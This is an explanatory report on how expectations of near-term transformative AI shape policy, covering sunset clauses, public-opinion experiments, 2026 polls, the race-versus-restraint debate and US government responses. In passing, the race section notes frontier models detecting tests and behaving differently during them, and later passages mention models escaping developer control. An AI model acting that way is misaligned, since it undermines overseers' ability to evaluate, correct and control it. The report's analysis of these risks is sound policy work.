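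Good rules can also lapse by accident. A 2015 American law protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a fight over the federal budget, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. An AI law with an expiry date might likewise lapse during an emergency because of an unrelated political dispute.

Uncertain timelines make any expiry date hard to choose. A law that ends in 2030 because forecasters expected transformative AI by then would no longer apply if the technology arrived in 2031. Companies may also wait out a short law instead of paying for good safeguards. Letting a rule expire does not undo the harm it has already done, such as driving a research group abroad.

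A sunset clause therefore suits restrictions whose main risk is that they will last too long, such as a licensing system. A scheduled review would suit a reporting rule better, because the rule does little harm if it continues by mistake, while a gap in the data could be harmful. Xavier recommends reviewing public bodies' AI controls every three or six months, and requiring each review to cover incidents and near misses. That pace would be impossible for a legislature but might be feasible for an agency.

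### Should governments bet on an early date?

Some measures are worthwhile only if transformative AI arrives soon. Clark gives the example of extreme security at AI laboratories, which would make theft harder but make life very unpleasant for the people who work there. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, few would regret the security. If it arrived in 2040, the security would have slowed research for years, and companies might have dropped it as a nuisance before it was needed, which would leave them less prepared than if they had waited.

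The formula counts only the extra cost of acting early, so a government should include this kind of backlash in it. A measure that people will tolerate for only two years is a poor choice against a danger that is probably ten years away, even if it would work when the danger arrives. It may be better to design the security system now, test it for a few weeks and keep it ready.

American limits on exports of advanced chips to China may be a bet on short timelines. In Forethought's essay, Ord suggests that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the limits may have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. If it arrives by 2028, China would have had much less time to catch up. Ord says the White House considered the danger of China building its own industry when it drafted the limits, but was focused on shorter timelines.

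Ord still thinks governments should prepare for early AI somewhat more than its probability alone would suggest, because the world would be least ready for it. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far and neglected slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to be in time.

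The same reasoning applies to a treaty or a new regulator. A measure that takes three years has an 86% chance of being in time at the lowest rate in the table, and a 41% chance at the middle rate. Even a 41% chance could easily justify the work if the measure would prevent a catastrophe and nothing faster would.

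## Do warnings that time is short change what the public supports?

Treaties and new regulators usually need public support, and many campaigners try to win it by warning that there is little time left to act. This tactic, called urgency framing, assumes that people who expect powerful AI soon will want governments to do more about it. One experiment has tested that assumption by varying the predicted arrival date. It found no such effect, though its questions were about jobs rather than safety.

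### What happens when researchers change the date?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but they wanted the same policies.

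UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only one of three forecasts, the one for 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss when each was analyzed separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, the shortest timelines may be the least persuasive. But one significant result out of three is weak evidence that the dates had different effects.

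The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a policy with 50% support, comparing two groups of that size would detect a true rise of eight percentage points about 80% of the time, but a rise of three points only about 20% of the time.

A bigger limitation is the choice of policies. Retraining helps people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't stop a model from escaping its developer's control. No published experiment seems to have varied the date of transformative AI and then asked about safety testing, licences or a pause. People whose views on retraining don't change when they hear that time is short might still want those policies.

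People may also have learned little from the near dates. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an American survey, found that the median respondent expected AGI in only two years. Someone who already believed that in March 2024 would hardly have been surprised by a forecast for 2026. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. This leaves fewer people for a warning to persuade.

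The result does fit earlier work. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation, but their support for policies to prepare workers did not rise.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of urgency worry that talk of future catastrophe makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how likely or able AI was to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments,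 how large the impact would be.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one point. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily have been chance. People thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones regardless of what they had read.

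The second experiment found some evidence that catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms. People who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. Any distraction is therefore probably small.

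These headlines were about how bad AI could be, not how soon, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of deadlines. They also tested individuals rather than institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention might still shift.

Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the subject to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work in advocacy and communications, so they know the problem well but also have a professional interest in the answer.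 Greater concern may also not be enough, since Menon and Zhang's forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, a subject that affects their own lives, without changing what they wanted done.

### What can climate deadlines teach?

Climate campaigners have used deadlines for much longer. In October 2018 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Readers of *AI 2027* made a similar mistake when they treated the most likely year in a wide range as a prediction.

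Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, grant that the 12-year figure may have helped create urgency, as the youth climate movement showed. But they expect deadlines to backfire. Politicians may extend a deadline instead of meeting it, for example by allowing a temporary overshoot of the temperature target. A government that had promised rules "before AGI" could similarly extend its deadline by adopting a stricter definition of AGI. Asayama and colleagues also fear that alarm will move only people already worried and alienate the rest, and that governments could use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian measures. Their article is a commentary, and they did not measure any of these effects.

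*The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* (Patterson et al., 2021) reviewed research on treating sustainability problems as emergencies and found both helpful and harmful effects. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* explains that an emergency can attract attention and give new groups a platform, but can also overwhelm people until they do nothing, or lead to quick decisions that treat only the symptoms. The review offers little support for the fear of authoritarianism, and co-author Linda Westman says in the University of Sheffield's *Climate emergencies* that the team had found no evidence so far of climate emergencies legitimising state control.

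In a later experiment, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven messages and exercises about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but only by 2.3%. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation, which if anything directs attention further away in time. Reading upsetting information made people 12% more willing to share a separate post about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy. None of the eleven increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced it. The experiment didn't test a deadline, so it is only indirect evidence about urgency, but it shows that a message can make people more willing to post about a problem without getting them to work harder on it.

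The climate findings may not apply to AI. Scientists measure the global temperature every year, and little changes on the day it passes 1.5°C. AI may have points where the danger rises suddenly, such as the training of a model that nobody can reliably delete, but nobody can measure how far away they are. People have also heard climate warnings for decades, and in the United States their reactions depend heavily on party. AI has divided the parties less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that AI regulation stood out among eight policy areas for its relative lack of polarisation. A warning about AI may therefore reach more people than one about the climate, though it could also make AI more partisan.

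### What do the 2026 polls show?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Polls soon afterwards found large majorities for safeguards and a slower pace, but earlier polls had found the same.

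The polls had different sponsors and asked different questions. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that Fox News asked voters directly about the urgency of AI regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, made voters choose between pairs of policies, including a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation at all. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a harder test of support because its question mentioned that standards might slow AI down. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a politician and frequent target of the AI industry. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) comes from a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University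 of Chicago's polling organisation.

| Source | Sponsor, date and respondents | What the poll asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | Fox News, May, registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute, June, voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 14% no regulation |
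| Gold | Bores's group, September, 1,502 registered voters | How fast is AI moving? | Half said too fast |
| AP-NORC | The centre, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University | The university, September, adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
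| Quinnipiac University | The same poll | What should AI companies do about the pace? (four options) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

The share of people who said AI was moving too fast was a half in one of these polls and 64% in another taken weeks later, but the two are hard to compare. Bores's poll covered registered voters, AP-NORC's covered all adults, and a small change in wording can easily move an answer by several points. Comparing polls that repeat a question is safer. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings apparently did not shift that opinion much, though a question about daily life may be a poor measure of fear about extinction.

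Support for strict rules also came before the warnings. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from another campaigning group, found that three quarters of American adults favoured strong regulation a year earlier. In the 2024 paper on sentient AI, 63% of respondents already supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

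Even a clear rise in September would not have shown that urgency caused it. Americans were already unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres, as Axios points out, and 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Annenberg found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Fear may make people want rules, but distrust of the companies could also cause both the fear and the wish for rules. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to give a near date to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half, as Menon and Zhang did for jobs.

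The polls also show that people can call something urgent without caring much about it. The day after Fox News published its figures, the magazine The Argument began polling 3,008 registered voters. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. In Bores's poll, AI came last of 13 issues.

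If warnings have an effect, it may therefore be on how much people care about AI rather than on which policies they favour. Because 86% already support safety standards, a warning could raise support by at most 14 points. It could do far more to move AI up from the bottom of people's list of priorities, and politicians pay more attention to a demand that might decide votes. An experiment that measures only support for a policy would miss that change.

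### What does a missed date cost?

Asayama and colleagues predict that people will grow cynical and trust the science less when an announced disaster does not happen. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) gives the example of a 2017 *Nature* article in which seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Once such a deadline passes, campaigners can say it is too late, which discourages people, or set a new date, which invites people to ignore that one too.

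Neither article measures how much trust was lost, but economists have measured the effect of false alarms about tornadoes. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that where more of the past warnings had been false, later tornadoes killed more people. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But tornado warnings come repeatedly from one official service, whereas warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another. One forecaster's mistake may do less damage to trust in the others, or the public may not distinguish between them.

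Forecasters can fairly reply that a year without transformative AI does not prove their probabilities wrong. The hypothetical forecaster described earlier gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance by the end of 2030. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, that forecaster should lower the 2030 figure to about 28%.

If AI doesn't arrive when forecast, forecasters should lose more trust the more confident they were. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic gives AI a 5% chance of arriving next year. If the forecaster said 10% and AI doesn't arrive, the listener should still think there is a 49% chance that the forecaster is the one who is right. If the forecaster said 60%, that should fall to 30%. Lifland and colleagues, who think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027,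 are therefore risking a lot of credibility on a single year, while Erdil, who gives a 20% chance before 2029, is risking little.

Repeated years without the event also count as evidence against a forecast. If a forecaster gives the event a 20% chance every year, they should expect five years in a row without it about a third of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. After ten such years, pointing out that the forecast was only 20% a year is a weak defense.

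The reply also assumes that people understand the warning as a probability. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outside it sounds like an engineer announcing that one plane in ten will crash. Someone who took Hubinger's figure of a little above 10% as a prediction of doom may feel deceived if humanity is still here in 2036, even though the figure meant that survival was far more likely. A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Programmers repaired many computer systems before 2000, and when little went wrong on 1 January, some people decided that there had never been a danger.

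Vague warnings protect forecasters from being proved wrong, but nobody can learn from them. If there has been no AI takeover by the end of 2029, nobody will be able to tell whether Christiano was mistaken to warn of a "high risk" within three years. A probability would have let people judge the warning fairly, especially alongside predictions of smaller events that they could check sooner.

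## Does urgency lead governments to slow AI down or to race?

Some people who think superintelligence is near want their government to slow developers down while it still can. Others want it to help its own developers build superintelligence before a rival does, and to drop any rule that slows them. In the United States, the idea of a race has shaped officials' statements more consistently than their actions.

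### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would be like having billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology let an American-led coalition defeat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough, and the winner might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

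Aschenbrenner expected China to compete seriously once its leaders understood what AGI was worth. China could build power stations faster than the United States, and could steal algorithms or a finished model from poorly guarded American laboratories. A dictator with superintelligence might then rule forever, because robot soldiers and police officers would never rebel.

Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion and thinks the leading country may have to stop for, say, six months in the middle of it. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. On this view, a safety rule that delays development by six months now is dangerous because it uses up the lead that would allow a pause for safety later. Once the United States was clearly winning, he would have it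 offer China a deal in which China accepts safety rules and the United States shares the benefits and leaves China's internal affairs alone.

The argument depends on short timelines. If superintelligence were 30 years away, a six-month delay today would hardly affect who built it first. Aschenbrenner considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

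Later versions of the argument for racing often leave out the step in which the leader uses its lead to work on safety. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung collect such statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and find that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

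Other successors keep both aims. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" should win the AGI race and also avert the existential risks the winner would still face. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published by Anthropic's chief executive in October 2025, combines honesty about risks with a commitment to American leadership.

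### The argument for mutual restraint

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose an AI race, that the race might start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it built.

Aschenbrenner's premise that a lead of a few months brings lasting dominance implies a danger of war, because a country about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least initially. He proposes a deal to prevent such an attack, but the United States would offer it only when it was clearly winning, when China would be most desperate.

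Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that perfect security is impossible, so rivals might steal research from an American project meant to beat them. They conclude that restraint is in the interest of every state involved. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

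The danger of war may be smaller than this reasoning implies. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many politicians dismiss as science fiction. Politicians who dismiss superintelligence also have little reason to race for it. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

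### Where the two arguments part

Supporters of racing and of restraint disagree about whether the winner could control the system, whether a rival would comply with an agreement, and whether anyone could verify compliance. To see how these questions are connected, suppose a country values winning at 100, a lasting agreement at 70, and either a rival's victory or a loss of control at 0 (the numbers are invented). If it races, it has an even chance of finishing first.

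If the winner has a 5% chance of losing control, racing is worth 47.5 on average, and an agreement is better if the chance that the rival secretly breaks it is below 32%. If the winner has a 50% chance of losing control, racing is worth 25, and the agreement is better up to a 64% chance of cheating. A government that is more afraid of losing control can therefore accept much weaker inspections.

A short timeline affects this calculation only indirectly, because the date of superintelligence is not one of its inputs. It leaves less time to learn how to control AI, which favours restraint, but also less time to set up inspections, which favours racing.

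Aschenbrenner treats control as a hard problem that extra months of work could solve. Rendall and colleagues are less optimistic, because training rewards what a system does and reveals little about why it does it. Frontier models can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently during them. Nobody knows how many months would be enough, or how long a lead the United States would therefore need. Dubach reviews the essays' forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and thinks research on deceptive AI has weakened the essays' case for optimism about safety.

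On compliance, Aschenbrenner argues that two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also understand the value of winning, so neither would stop. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not seem to be racing, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The public evidence does not rule out a secret programme, though, and American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, is hopeful for a different reason, because an authoritarian government may not want an AI that even it cannot control. VandeHei wants the United States both to win the race and to agree on a framework with China, and thinks its current lead gives it the leverage to do so.

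Aschenbrenner bases his doubts about verification on a comparison with nuclear weapons. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheater would have gained little by building a few more. If both had disarmed almost completely, a small secret arsenal could have been decisive. An AI agreement would resemble near-total disarmament if a few months' lead could decide everything. Rendall and colleagues accept that better algorithms will probably weaken any such agreement in the long run, which gives supporters of restraint a reason to hurry too.

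Both sides have reason to support some of the same measures. Better security at AI laboratories protects an American lead and keeps dangerous models from spreading. Countries can share research on controlling AI, since no government benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

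### How a threat becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory, an account of how political issues become security issues, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A politician or official presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", such as a nation. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

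Urgency can lead to opposite policies partly because people can differ on the referent object, meaning what they believe AI threatens. If it is the nation, the danger is a rival with better AI, so the emergency measure is to build faster. Those who see a threat to humanity consider the technology itself the danger, and their emergency measure is to stop.

Scholars call an appeal on behalf of all humanity "macrosecuritisation". *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall 2026) examines why such an appeal failed for the atomic bomb. In a forum post about the article, Rendall explains that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity's future or required extraordinary measures. States built the bomb anyway and still rely on it. Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI.

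Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions in the theory's account of the speaker, the speech and the audience. The theory also cannot separate false alarms from true ones, because it is about whether people accept a threat, not whether the threat exists. A government that took emergency powers to deflect an asteroid would fit the theory equally well whether the asteroid was real or invented.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that urgency would move decisions about AI into bodies such as the US National Security Council and the G7, which exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries. O'Shaughnessy also warned that a belief that superintelligence was imminent could push decisions about chip exports towards extreme options.

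### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians and Air Force officers warned that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In early 1960, an official intelligence estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

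The missile gap fits securitization theory only in part. Much of the public accepted the threat, but the response went largely through ordinary politics, with an election and votes in Congress on the military budget. The case is more useful as an example of how a build-up can continue after its original justification has proved false. Kennedy expanded the missile programme in early 1961, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, although officials had known for years that the original gap did not exist. They also had other reasons for the build-up, including later Soviet deployments.

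Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies. They note that groups with inside information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. A past false alarm doesn't prove that the current one is false, but it is a good reason to check what China is doing before trying to match its reported efforts. Checking is harder for AI because satellites can photograph launchers and data centres but can't show how capable a model is.

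### The export controls of autumn 2026

The export controls of October and November 2026 are a more recent test. On October 16, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

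An American rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely.

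Both governments acted faster than ordinary lawmaking allows. The American rule was an interim final rule, which usually takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. China requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance even before the list is final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But neither had to suspend normal politics. American export rules have long been exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first, and Congress was debating stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill in early December.

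*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, also finds that the three describe threats in similar language but respond in ways that depend on their existing institutions. The autumn controls therefore look more like the routine growth of security policy than emergency measures.

American policy has also been inconsistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would hardly have done so if it believed a few months' lead would decide who dominated the world. Commercial interests seem to matter as much as the supposed race.

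The November rule slows Chinese companies but does not itself slow American developers. This lengthens the American lead, which the United States could use to take more time on safety or to pull further ahead. The rule may also make an agreement harder to reach, since China could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to win.

### Can companies that build AI be trusted to warn about it?

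Much of the urgency comes from companies that sell AI. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges, which are that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

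Anthropic's main defence is the racing argument applied to companies. In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company will now keep pace with its rivals even when a release would be unsafe. As with countries, the defence works only if the leader eventually uses its lead for safety, and Anthropic has made that harder to believe by withdrawing a promise to pause.

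Other critics doubt the warnings themselves. When Anthropic proposed a verifiable slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He also thought AI's growing share of the company's code showed that AI was a helpful tool, not that it had made a great leap. METR's October study has since provided stronger evidence of acceleration than that share of code. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects instead that the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from today's chatbots.

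People's motives for giving a warning do not determine whether it is true. Giansiracusa signed the November statement with Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They can both accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy because the accusation does not depend on whether the danger is real or exaggerated.

A speaker's motives affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose the listener thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real. If a company would warn of it 90% of the time when it was real and 60% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the listener's estimate to only 27%. If an independent expert would also warn 90% of the time when the danger was real, but only 10% of the time when it was not, the expert's warning should raise the estimate to 69%.

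Some warnings come from people with less to gain. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also does not always seem to exaggerate. In August, it publicly described a smaller speed-up in its research than it had estimated privately.

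Supporters of racing also have financial interests. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that from 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses of their AI to seeking defence partnerships. Companies with defence customers may profit from the belief that AI is a contest between nations.

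A government can check some claims about AI even if it cannot judge how trustworthy the people making them are. For example, a regulator with legal powers could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study, and similar access at every other frontier developer.

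## What did governments do after the warnings of September 2026?

By the summer of 2026 the US government could examine frontier models before their release, but only if developers agreed. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on a classified test of hacking ability.

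This part of the order covered cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. It also expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. Even so, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. Trump had recently backed away from another proposed order, which was partly inspired by the release of Anthropic's Mythos. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the final text nearly matches a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The order therefore cannot have been a response to the September warnings, and the change in policy seems to have begun with Mythos's capabilities.

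The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the framework, since 30 days of access before release would come too late for a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

### The week after Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X that drew over 110 million views. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up a stake in the company by leaving. Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later. Giving up that stake makes his warning more believable.

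Several people who still worked at Anthropic repeated the warning. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks said that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, an idea Representative Ted Lieu had also raised privately with Democratic leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

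Lieu was also promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy wanted companies to control the switch instead. A kill switch works only on copies the developer runs, so it would not stop a stolen model or one that people had already downloaded.

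A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee because its staff could learn about AI on behalf of everyone else. Moran co-sponsored the kill-switch bill but asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the fears were overstated and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

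Johnson also argued that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But competitors that slow down together may face an antitrust lawsuit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for developers to pace their work and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let them hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

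On 18 September, three days after Johnson's remarks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit gives cautious companies another reason to wait for the government to clarify the law before acting.

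### Why did Congress not act before the election?

One reason was that the House had only a few days left in session before the November midterm elections when Coxon's post appeared. Solender counted four on 11 September, followed by a six-week recess. Johnson planned a vote on a bill about data centres but gave no sign of a broader effort on AI.

The Senate had a bill in progress but no agreement. Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were building on legislation they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working with them. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed light regulation and refused to override state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. According to Roll Call, several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week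 after the post.

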